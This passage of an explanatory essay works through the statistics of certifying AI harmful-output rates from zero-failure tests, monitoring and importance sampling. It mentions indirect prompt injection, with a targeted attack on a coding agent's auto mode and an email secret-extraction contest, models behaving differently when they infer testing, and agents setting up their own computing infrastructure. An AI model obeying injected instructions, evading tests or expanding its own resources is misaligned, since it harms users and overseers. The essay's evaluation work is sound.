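The log alone wasn't enough to make either decision, but the reruns led to the correct decision in both cases. They took 15% as many agent calls as the full live tests of both gates, though this overstates the saving because a smaller live test would have been enough. The reruns took half as many calls as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions nine times out of ten.

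Both figures exclude the calls used to create the log. If the organisation had to create the log for this purpose, the smaller live test would take less than half as many calls as the log and reruns together. The log also has to record when harm occurred. In one test of a gate that stops episodes, omitting the timing raised the upper bound on harm from 6.4% to 15.9%, because testers couldn't tell whether the harm came before the stop.

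In all four comparisons, live tests gave a harm rate 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than reruns did. Such errors hardly matter for a 25% threshold, but an error of 0.8 points is most of a 1% threshold.

Replaying logged episodes didn't help with a new model. Given the same inputs and seeds, the old model reproduced all 99 episodes and the new one reproduced none. Even with the old model, changing the GPU programs left only two episodes unchanged, and changing the numerical precision left only one. Replay is therefore promising for changes to gates and filters, but a new model needs a fresh test.

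### Certifying many releases

When updates are frequent, running a fresh test on each version raises the chance of at least one false certificate. If twenty versions each have a true rate exactly at the threshold, and each gets its own test at the 5% level, that chance is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%. This is close to the worst case. If all twenty had a true rate of 2%, the chance of any passing a 299-run test would be under 5%.

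Whether 64% is too high depends on the claim. Someone who uses only the current version cares about that version's test, which still has a 5% error level. A regulator who wants no unsafe version to be certified needs to control the error across all releases. For twenty releases, the Bonferroni correction lowers each test's error level to 0.25%, which raises the zero-failure budget from 299 runs to 597.

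If nobody knows how many releases there will be, the i-th release can use an error level of 5%/(i(i + 1)). The sum of these levels never exceeds 5%, however many releases there are. At a 1% threshold, the first release needs 368 runs with no harmful output, the second needs 477 and the twentieth needs 900.

Comparing each version only with the one before it is worse than using a fixed threshold, because small increases can add up. Suppose a developer approves any update that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the harmful-output rate. A system that starts at 0.2% could reach 2.2% after twenty approved updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this gradual deterioration "bio-creep", a term from drug testing. It occurred regularly in their simulations of simple approval policies that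 didn't control the error over time. A fixed threshold prevents this deterioration because every version has to pass the same test.

Feng, Emerson and Simon also propose policies that limit the expected number of bad approvals over a long series. These use alpha-investing, in which each test uses up part of an error budget and a successful test restores some of it. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such methods control the error only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. For a chatbot, the distribution may well shift over twenty releases as users change their habits.

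### Monitoring after release

Testers can also label a random sample of outputs from the deployed system and watch for a rise in the failure rate. Suppose the rate was 0.5% at release and has since doubled to 1%. If testers label 1,830 outputs and raise an alarm at 15 or more failures, they have an 81% chance of detecting the change. If the rate is still 0.5%, the chance of a false alarm is just under 5%.

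The number of outputs needed to detect a doubling of the harmful-output rate is roughly inversely proportional to the original rate. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 9,150 outputs, and detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about 91,500.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart updates after every output, so testers don't have to wait for a full batch. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. It resembles Wald's sequential test, except that it is designed to detect a rise in the rate and its score can't fall below its starting point. For a rise from 0.5% to 1%, the log steps are those of the earlier Wald example with the signs reversed, so a failure adds 0.693 to the score and a clean run subtracts 0.00504.

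These numbers are easier to use if they are rescaled so that a clean run subtracts 1 point and a failure adds 138. The score starts at 0, and testers raise an alarm when it reaches 700. If failures are occasional, the clean runs between them cancel the points they add. At a failure rate of 0.5%, failures are 200 runs apart on average, so the score tends to drift back to 0. At 1%, they are only 100 runs apart, so it tends to climb.

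| True rate | Average number of runs before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (unchanged) | about 25,000 |
| 1% | about 1,450 |
| 5% | about 125 |

If people label 100 outputs a day, the chart takes about two weeks to detect a doubled rate and gives a false alarm about once every eight months. A higher alarm level would make false alarms rarer but detection slower. Without the floor at 0, a long clean record would build up a large negative score, and many extra failures would have to occur after a bad update before anyone noticed.

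The chart also responds if users start sending riskier prompts, so an alarm doesn't prove that the provider changed the model. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM charts as an alternative way to analyse their log probabilities. This would detect changes to the model without labelling. It makes sense to use both methods, because a log-probability check can detect an update within a day or two, but only labelled outputs show whether the update made the system more harmful. An alarm from either should suspend the certificate until the current version passes a new test.

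## What do published zero-failure results say about deployed systems?

A published zero-failure result puts an upper bound on the system's failure rate for prompts like those in the test, and the bound is usually loose. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the exact upper bound is 0.57%. At that rate, a service that produces 10 million outputs a day would produce about 57,000 harmful ones. The bound applies to the service only if its users' requests resemble the test prompts.

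### How much the benchmarks can show

The eight suites in Kaur's audit include XSTest (250 prompts), StrongREJECT (313), HarmBench (400), AdvBench (520) and a Chinese subset of SafetyBench (2,100 questions). The table gives the chance that a system passes a test of a given size with no failures, assuming independent prompts. The last row gives the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures.

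| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| **Upper bound if clean** | 1.2% | 0.57% | 0.14% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

Two of the named suites, XSTest and SafetyBench, don't measure harmful output, so a perfect score on either would put no bound on the harmful-output rate. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur includes them because people cite them to support the same kind of deployment claim.

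Some well-known suites are smaller still. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a page in a Stanford group's benchmark catalogue, lists a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms. It marks the set as saturated, which normally means that models score too close to the maximum for the set to separate them. If a model handles all 100 requests safely, the upper bound on its harmful-output rate is 3.0%. The recorded scores include intermediate ratings, so an average of 0.99 could come from one fully unsafe reply or two half-safe ones. To count failures, readers need the responses to individual items, which they can download for this suite.

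### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur measures the worth of a result by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. For n prompts without a failure, it is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Here p_u is the harmful-output rate of the unsafe system and p_s is that of the safe one. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by the ratio Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. If Λ₀ is 1, the result is no evidence either way.

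Kaur mostly sets p_s to half of p_u, because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction. Someone who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely would end up with these probabilities after a 520-prompt test:

| Rates compared | Chance of the higher rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

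In the top row, even a test with one failure favours the safer system, because a system with a 1% rate would average about five failures. In the other rows, a clean result is weak evidence and a single failure is stronger evidence. With 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%.

Even if the alternative is a system that never fails, the most favourable comparison possible, 520 clean prompts leave a 37% chance that the rate is 0.1%, assuming the two were equally likely beforehand. The factor of two therefore doesn't explain why clean results are such weak evidence at low rates.

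Kaur concludes from the formula that 100,000 clean prompts can't even halve the odds that the system is the worse one if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur therefore argues that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for such harms and look for other evidence. Kaur assumes a budget of 100,000 prompts, but Angell and colleagues took 10,000 samples for each of 313 queries, or about 3.1 million in total. The number of runs is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, but independent prompts are harder to get.

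The same ratio applies to red-teaming, in which people or programs search for harmful behaviour and adapt as they go. Here the trial is a whole campaign, and the rates are its chances of success against an unsafe system and a safe one. In one of Kaur's invented examples, these are 90% and 10%. One failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, and the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeds against safe systems 85% of the time, one failure cuts the odds by only a third, so a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a red team's failure reassuring.

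To use this, testers need a positive control, meaning a model they know to be unsafe, and must measure how often the red team succeeds against it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. The rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate because someone must first establish that those models are acceptable.

Kaur's audit is also limited because it took its harm rates from sparse published estimates and measured none of them on the suites. Quite large errors in those rates would not change the conclusion that 520 prompts are enough at 1% and far too few at 0.01%, but they might change the specific percentages for statistical power.

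### What developers report

A preliminary review by Kaur covered nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Across all nine, only one yes-or-no harm rate was reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures described how strongly results were correlated, so readers couldn't calculate a bound for a wider population of prompts.

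Kaur proposes a reporting template and argues that developers already have nearly all the information it requires. They do have k, n, the number of responses per prompt, and the exact bound, but it seems many would first have to measure the success rates against safe and unsafe control models.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. It acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on evaluations somebody built. It also recommends that evaluations account for the severity of harm. A count of failures doesn't, because a slightly wrong drug dose and a working weapon design each add one to k. A developer who cares about the difference needs a separate threshold and sample budget for each level of harm.

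Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI safety evaluations the way scientists read papers in a journal club, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. For a zero-failure result, the answer to the first question should include what n counts.

Official guidance doesn't set the threshold. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is voluntary. It specifies no maximum harm rate or minimum number of runs, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable. NIST's later report on statistical models, described earlier, covers how to estimate performance and its uncertainty. A developer who certifies that a system's harmful-output rate is below 1% has therefore chosen that threshold and should explain the choice.

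### Zero successes in 720 attempts

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a safety classifier replaces requests for the user's approval. Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that new sessions on three paid plans would use this mode from 14 August.

One danger for such agents is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test for this. According to a passage from Anthropic quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company tested 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, using the software versions available on 17 July. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Since 72 × 10 = 720, the figure appears to be the number of attempts per model.

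This is better reporting than in most of the documents Kaur reviewed, because readers can work out the bounds for themselves:

| Assumption | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| All 720 attempts are independent | 0.42% |
| Correlation of 0.2 within a scenario, beta-binomial model | 0.77% |
| Correlation of 0.5 within a scenario, beta-binomial model | 1.4% |
| Each scenario is one trial | 4.1% |

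The 0.42% bound holds for the average failure rate over these 72 scenarios, if testers ran each one ten times from a fresh start. For a wider population of attacks, only the 4.1% bound avoids an assumption about correlation, and it still requires that the 72 be a random sample from that population. Withholding the scenarios from Anthropic usefully prevented it from tuning the system to them, but didn't make them a random sample of the attacks that users will meet.

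A chart of the results gave the rate as 0.00%. A single success in the 720 attempts would have made it 0.14%, so the second decimal place suggests more precision than the sample can provide.

On 26 August, the security researcher wunderwuzzi reported a targeted attack on the same model and mode that succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample (*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026). A commentary on the attack, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts as three of five runs for the main version, and three of five and four of five for two configurations of a variant. The exact 95% interval for the true rate given three successes in five is wide, from 15% to 95%, but even the low end is far above every figure in the table.

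The two results are consistent. If testers had included the new attack as a 73rd scenario, with a 60% success rate and zero for all the others, the average would have been 0.6/73 = 0.8%, which is above 0.42% and well below 4.1%. But an attacker who knows which scenario works has no reason to choose one at random. Heaton (2026) similarly argues in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that a fixed list of scenarios can't measure an attack that somebody designs later, after studying the defences.

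Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic responded that the behaviour is working as designed. The developer and the researcher may therefore disagree about whether such a run counts as a failure, so a report of zero failures needs to define failure precisely enough to settle this in advance. wunderwuzzi's advice to users, to run the agent in an isolated environment and monitor it, applies either way.

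A June post by Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract secrets from an AI assistant by emailing it, and none succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.05% if each email counts as an independent trial, or 0.15% if each person does.

The participants could invent their own attacks, which makes the contest a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. But they all attacked one assistant, running Claude Opus 4.6 with one set of written rules against email attacks, and nobody knows how often they would have beaten a weaker assistant. If the organiser repeated the contest with an older model and the participants quickly got the secret, the original result of zero successful attacks would be much more impressive.

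### From test prompts to real requests

Let h(x) be the chance that the system gives a harmful answer to prompt x. If prompt x has probability Q(x) in the test and P(x) in deployment, the two harmful-output rates are

p_test = Σ Q(x) · h(x)  and  p_deploy = Σ P(x) · h(x)

A test with no failures limits only the first sum. Suppose a system fails on every request of one kind and on no others, and that kind makes up one in 100,000 test prompts but a tenth of real requests. The system has a 99.7% chance of completing 299 test runs without a failure, yet it fails on 10% of real requests. If such requests were even rarer in the test and more common in deployment, the deployment failure rate could be arbitrarily close to 100%. The test therefore puts no limit on that rate without an assumption connecting P and Q.

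One possible assumption is that no prompt is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test. Then P(x) ≤ w · Q(x) for every x, and

p_deploy ≤ w · p_test

With w = 5, certifying a deployed rate below 1% requires a test rate below 0.2%, which takes 1,497 clean runs instead of 299.

Real traffic will probably include some requests that the test could never have drawn. If these make up a share c of deployment, and the rest follows the test distribution, the deployed rate is at most p_test + c. To certify a 1% threshold when c = 0.5%, testing has to establish a rate below 0.5%, which takes 598 clean runs. If c is 1% or more, no number of runs can certify that threshold this way, because the system might fail on every unfamiliar request.

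Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared words, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. A neural measure of meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them isn't good evidence about deployment.

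These similarity scores can't be turned into a value of w or c. They also describe ordinary use, and Kaur points out that a benchmark of attacks could be unlike ordinary traffic yet close to what real attackers send. Checking that would take a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur couldn't find one, and would rather see somebody build it than enlarge the existing benchmarks.

A developer can test more directly by drawing prompts at random from recent traffic. This still assumes that next month's requests will resemble last month's. Sampling this way works well for measuring the average rate over all users, but attacks may be so rare in the logs that a sample of 299 contains none. A developer worried about attackers therefore needs a separate test for them.

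Matching the prompts is still not enough if the model behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested. h(x) then differs between the test and deployment, and neither w nor c accounts for this difference.

### Certifying a stated distribution of conversations

Testers can specify the distribution that their claim covers instead of assuming that a benchmark is representative. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversations with several turns. Its framework, C3LLM, builds a graph from a set of queries by linking those with similar meanings. Testers draw a random sequence of queries from the graph and put them to the model in order, keeping the earlier turns in its context. A judge checks every answer, and the conversation counts as one failure if any answer reveals the harmful information that the sequence is meant to elicit, such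 as how to build a bomb.

Because each conversation is an independent draw, the failures follow the binomial model and an ordinary confidence interval applies. Wang and colleagues define three kinds of distribution:

- **Random node:** each query comes at random from the whole set, without repeats.
- **Graph path:** each query is a neighbour of the one before, so the conversation stays coherent. In one version the last query must come from a list of harmful ones.
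- **Adaptive with rejection:** after an answer, the next query tends to move closer to the harmful goal. After a refusal, it tends to move away.

The certified lower bound on the failure rate was as high as 70% for the worst model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had the lowest risks, and Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

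The certificate covers one model with one judge, one set of queries, one conversation length and one rule for choosing the next query. Within those limits, a high lower bound is convincing evidence of a problem because it shows that a simple random procedure often gets catastrophic answers, but a bound of 70% doesn't show that 70% of users would get them.

An upper bound from the same procedure would be much less reassuring. Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 queries, which allows up to 10 billion conversations of five queries each. If a test on uniformly random conversations certified a failure rate below 1%, nearly 100 million of the possible conversations could still fail every time, and an attacker would need to find only one.

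The paper also states that an interval of 40% to 60% means at least 40% of the possible sequences can produce catastrophic output. That is correct only when all sequences are equally likely. If one sequence had a 40% chance of being drawn, it alone could account for the whole lower bound.

### Many users and many attempts

Even a correct upper bound on the harmful-output rate p may allow a lot of harm at scale. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a system that produces 10 million outputs a day averages 100 failures a day. Certifying that the rate is no higher than this takes 299,572 runs without a failure.

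By the rule of three, n clean runs are compatible with up to about 3N/n expected failures among N deployed outputs. To show that 10 million outputs a day contain fewer than one failure on average, testers would need about 30 million clean runs. For most products, counting failures after release is a more realistic way to estimate rates that low.

The chance of at least one failure in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. It grows almost in proportion to N at first and then levels off near 100%:

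| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The exact bound fits neatly into this formula. After n clean runs, (1 − p) is at least α^(1/n) with the stated confidence, so the chance of a failure in N further attempts is at most

1 − α^(N/n)

With α = 0.05 and N = n, this limit is 95%, so a clean test of 720 runs can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next 720. For 100 further attempts, the limit is 34%. Lowering that to 1% would take about 29,800 clean runs, or 298 for each attempt the certificate allows.

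The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of producing a harmful output and is independent of the others. In the earlier ten-prompt example, an attacker who kept resending one random prompt succeeded far less often than one who tried every prompt. Predicting the risk over many attempts from a small test therefore requires knowing how the harmful-output rate varies between prompts.

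### Campaigns that keep their progress

Some harms take several steps. For example, an agent might have to pass four milestones to set up its own computing infrastructure. Evaluators often test each milestone separately, starting the agent from a prepared state, because complete successes are too rare to observe. A "clean sheet" means the agent never passed any milestone in these tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* examines what a clean sheet implies about a campaign of B attempts, where each try at a milestone counts as one attempt.

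The answer depends on what an unsuccessful attempt erases. If it sends the agent back to the start, the agent has to pass all k milestones in an unbroken run. There are B − k + 1 places where such a run could end, so the chance of completing the task is at most

(B − k + 1) · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k

where p₁ to p_k are the chances of passing each milestone. If the agent keeps its progress, its k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, and the number of places becomes C(B, k), the number of ways to choose k attempts from B. With four milestones, a 1% chance of passing each and 100 attempts, the chance of completing the task is about one in a million if progress is lost and 1.8% if it is kept.

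The paper applies this to a case with ten tests at each of four milestones, all unsuccessful. The aim is to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that a campaign has at most a 1% chance of success. If all four milestones have the same chance of success p, forty tests without a success rule out values of p above 1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8% at that confidence level.

If every unsuccessful attempt erases all progress, the bound for B attempts at p = 8.8% is (B − 3) × 0.006%, which reaches 1% at 169 attempts. A more precise calculation raises that limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same zero-failure result keeps the chance below 1% for only ten attempts.

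The extra evidence a longer campaign requires depends on how much progress the agent can save. In the paper's four-milestone examples with rare successes, allowing ten times as many attempts multiplies the number of clean tests required by about 1.8 if the agent loses all progress, 3.2 if it saves its progress halfway, and ten if it saves progress after every milestone. An agent that writes files and keeps notes between attempts is probably closer to the last case. A report of clean milestone tests should therefore state what the deployed agent can keep between attempts.

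All of these bounds depend on what the paper calls the transport assumption, which is that at every point in a real campaign, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than in the tests from prepared states. It isn't enough for the average chance to stay within that limit. Suppose that a hidden circumstance makes every attempt succeed in 1% of campaigns, and every attempt fails in the rest. Tests that each start a fresh campaign would show a 1% chance at each milestone. For a two-milestone task and two attempts, multiplying gives a risk of 0.01%, but the real risk is 1%, a hundred times higher. The milestone tests can't reveal this because each one observes only a single step.

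## Can very rare failures be bounded with fewer runs?

Testers can bound a very rare failure with far fewer runs only by adding an assumption they can't check with those runs. If they use the counts alone, they can't reduce the number of runs by much. Certifying a rate below 1 in a million takes 2,995,731 clean runs with the exact bound, 2,705,541 with Wilson's and about 1.9 million with the Jeffreys prior. The Wilson and Jeffreys methods need fewer runs because they allow more false certification.

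Angell and colleagues generated three million short answers for each of five models, so generating that many is feasible. Labelling them is harder. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, people have to read about 30,000 harmless outputs. If each run is a 20-minute agent episode, three million runs take a million hours of agent time, or about six weeks with 1,000 copies running at once.

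### The same problem in aircraft and cars

Reliability engineers faced the same problem with flight software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At exactly that rate, 10,000 copies running continuously would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

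Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, without strong prior beliefs, someone who has watched a system run for a given time without failing should expect only about an even chance that it will run as long again. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires observing a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

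In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much test driving it would take to bound the death rate of self-driving cars. There were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

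### How much prior evidence can help

Engineers certify aircraft using design reviews, proofs about parts of the software and the record of similar systems, as well as test hours. A Bayesian can express this additional evidence as a prior. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence increases confidence, but doubted that it could do so by the several orders of magnitude needed.

A short calculation supports them. Suppose that, before any testing, an assessor gives some probability to the system never failing, and has no view on how the remaining probability is spread. The worst case puts all of it on a failure rate exactly at the threshold, because that is the unsafe rate most likely to produce a clean test. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed this kind of reasoning, known as conservative Bayesian inference. For a threshold of 1 in a million, it gives:

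| Prior probability that the system never fails | Clean runs needed for 95% probability of meeting the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out 90% sure still needs 750,000 runs. One who starts out 95% sure needs none, but the certificate then depends entirely on the prior.

It is also strange to believe that a language model never fails, since such a model normally gives every token some probability. If the assessor is instead 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million, the budget is about 830,000 runs. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the rate is below 1 in a million, no number of clean runs is guaranteed to help, because the true rate might be just below the threshold or exactly at it, and the assessor can't distinguish these cases from clean runs alone.

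### Multiplying the bounds for separate stages

Suppose a harmful output reaches the user only if the model produces it and a filter then misses it. If the model's harmful-output rate is a and the filter misses a share b of those outputs, the system's rate is a × b. Multiplying an upper bound on a by an upper bound on b therefore gives an upper bound on the system's rate, which can be very small even if neither of the two bounds is.

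Testing the model and the filter separately reduces the number of tests from 2,995,731 to 2,996. Suppose the model produces harmful outputs at rate a and the filter misses them at rate b. If testers run the model n times and put n harmful outputs through the filter, the chance that neither test finds a failure is about e^(−n(a + b)). Among all pairs with a × b equal to 1 in a million, a + b is smallest when both are 1 in 1,000. The chance of false certification is therefore at most e^(−0.002n), which falls below 5% after 1,498 clean tests of each stage.

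The same principle applies to the forty unsuccessful milestone tests in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. They put an upper bound of about 0.006% on the chance of passing all four milestones in one unbroken attempt, whereas forty failed attempts at the whole task would lower the bound only to 8.8%.

The weak point is the dependence between stages. Testers may have to evaluate the filter on harmful outputs from an older model, as they may when testing a judge, and the filter may miss exactly the rare failures that the new model produces. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a result by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) for systems that fail only when every component fails. They found that testing the components separately gives no advantage over testing the whole system if nothing is assumed about how the component failures depend on each other.

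Such dependence does occur. In 1986, Knight and Leveson compared 27 independently written versions of one program. In a million tests, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli objected to reliability claims based on redundant software because failures may be dependent, and verifying independence at such low failure rates would take an infeasible amount of testing.

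### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare probability by drawing from a different model that fails more often, called the proposal model, and correcting for the difference. Let P(y) be the probability that the tested model gives answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal model gives it. Testers draw N answers from the proposal model, give each harmful one the weight P(y)/Q(y), give each harmless one zero, and take the average:

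p̂ = (1/N) · Σ h(y_i) · P(y_i)/Q(y_i)

Here h(y) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Each harmful answer appears with probability Q(y) and contributes P(y)/Q(y) when it does, so its average contribution is P(y). Summing these averages over all harmful answers gives p. Q(y) must be above zero for every harmful answer the tested model can give.

Suppose there are only two harmful answers, A and B, and their combined probability is 1.5 in a million. The table compares two proposal models:

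| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the tested model | 0.6 in a million | 0.9 in a million |
| Probability under a good proposal | 20% | 30% |
| Weight | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Probability under a poor proposal | 50% | 1 in a million |
| Weight | 0.0000012 | 0.9 |

In 1,000 draws from the good proposal, about 500 are harmful, and the estimate is 500 × 0.000003/1,000, or 1.5 in a million. Its standard error is 3% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 670 million runs for the same precision.

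The poor proposal produces harmful answers just as often, but almost all are A. In 99.9% of tests, B never appears among the 1,000 draws, and the estimate is about 0.6 in a million, again with an apparent standard error of 3%. The tester would conclude that the system easily meets a threshold of 1 in a million, although its true rate is 1.5 in a million. In the other 0.1% of tests, a single B raises the estimate to about 900 in a million, so the estimates are right on average even though nearly all of them are too low.

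The method could give a valid upper bound if testers knew how much the proposal model amplifies every harmful answer. If each were at least 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the tested model, then 2,995 clean runs of the proposal model would certify that the tested model's harmful-output rate is below 1 in a million. But a proposal can't amplify every possible answer, because its probabilities must also add up to 1. Testers therefore have to assume that it amplifies the harmful answers they haven't seen.

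### Importance sampling on language models

Angell and colleagues built proposal models by activation steering, which changes a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They found the direction in which activations differ between harmful and harmless requests and partly removed it, which made the model less likely to refuse.

Too much steering would make the proposal's answers unlike the tested model's, so the method includes two adjustments. One mixes the token probabilities of the steered and original models, and the other returns to the original model after the first few tokens. The method uses a tenth of the queries to choose the settings that should give the most stable weights.

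They then compared 1,000 weighted samples per query with 10,000 ordinary ones, on 313 harmful queries and five models. The weighted estimates generally agreed with the ordinary ones and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 weighted samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary runs have a 95% chance of showing no failure. The method also worked for sycophancy and for hallucination (making up facts), with larger gains where the behaviour was rarer.

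The check is weakest for the rarest failures. If 10,000 ordinary samples contain ten harmful answers, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%, so the reference rate is imprecise. Angell and colleagues also left out queries whose ordinary samples contained no harmful answers, and those queries matter most for a very low threshold. The judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates too.

The wording of a prompt can matter more than any of these errors. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. The worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 0.15%. A very low estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence about similar prompts.

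Importance sampling also misses bad prompts that the testers never drew, just as ordinary reruns do. Suppose one prompt in 500,000 always produces harm and the others never do, so the average rate is 2 in a million. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts has a 99.8% chance of missing all the bad ones, even with a perfect estimate for every prompt drawn.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied rare inputs instead, estimating how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular next token when it always takes the most likely one. Averaged over eight input distributions, importance sampling had smaller errors than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal scores. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.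 Both papers concern single tokens, which are much simpler than harmful answers.

### Reaching rarer events

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the proposal instead of steering it. They adjust a copy of the model's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Training needs no examples of the event, only a related signal that the tester can increase. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of the delete command.

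Tests of the method covered more than 300 events, mostly the appearance of a chosen token, because ordinary runs can give accurate reference values for these. At every step the model calculates a probability for the token, even if the software draws a different one. Adding up those probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears during a run, so even runs where it never appears contribute to the estimate. The same approach would work for a safety test if one specific token defined the failure.

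For token events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not to decide whether a system is just below a threshold. Yang and colleagues also warn that well-behaved importance weights don't guarantee that the proposal distribution covers failures nobody has observed.

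In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once, without using a proposal model. They pause at checkpoints and give more continuations to partial answers that look likely to become harmful. Suppose two of 100 partial answers look likely to become harmful. They replace those two with 50 copies that share the pair's total weight of 2%, so each copy carries 0.04%, and keep 50 others that share the remaining 98%. If five of the copies end in harm and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.04% = 0.2%.

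This estimate is unbiased however the software judges which answers are promising, and testers can reuse the samples if they later change the definition of harm. But a single test can still be unreliable. If harmful answers usually start out looking innocent, most tests will underestimate the rate.

### Extrapolating to more prompts and more attempts

Testers can use the failure probabilities they can measure to predict those they can't. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's chance p of producing the behaviour and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are, and extends the line to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a straight line for many distributions.

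For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and a straight line means that it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
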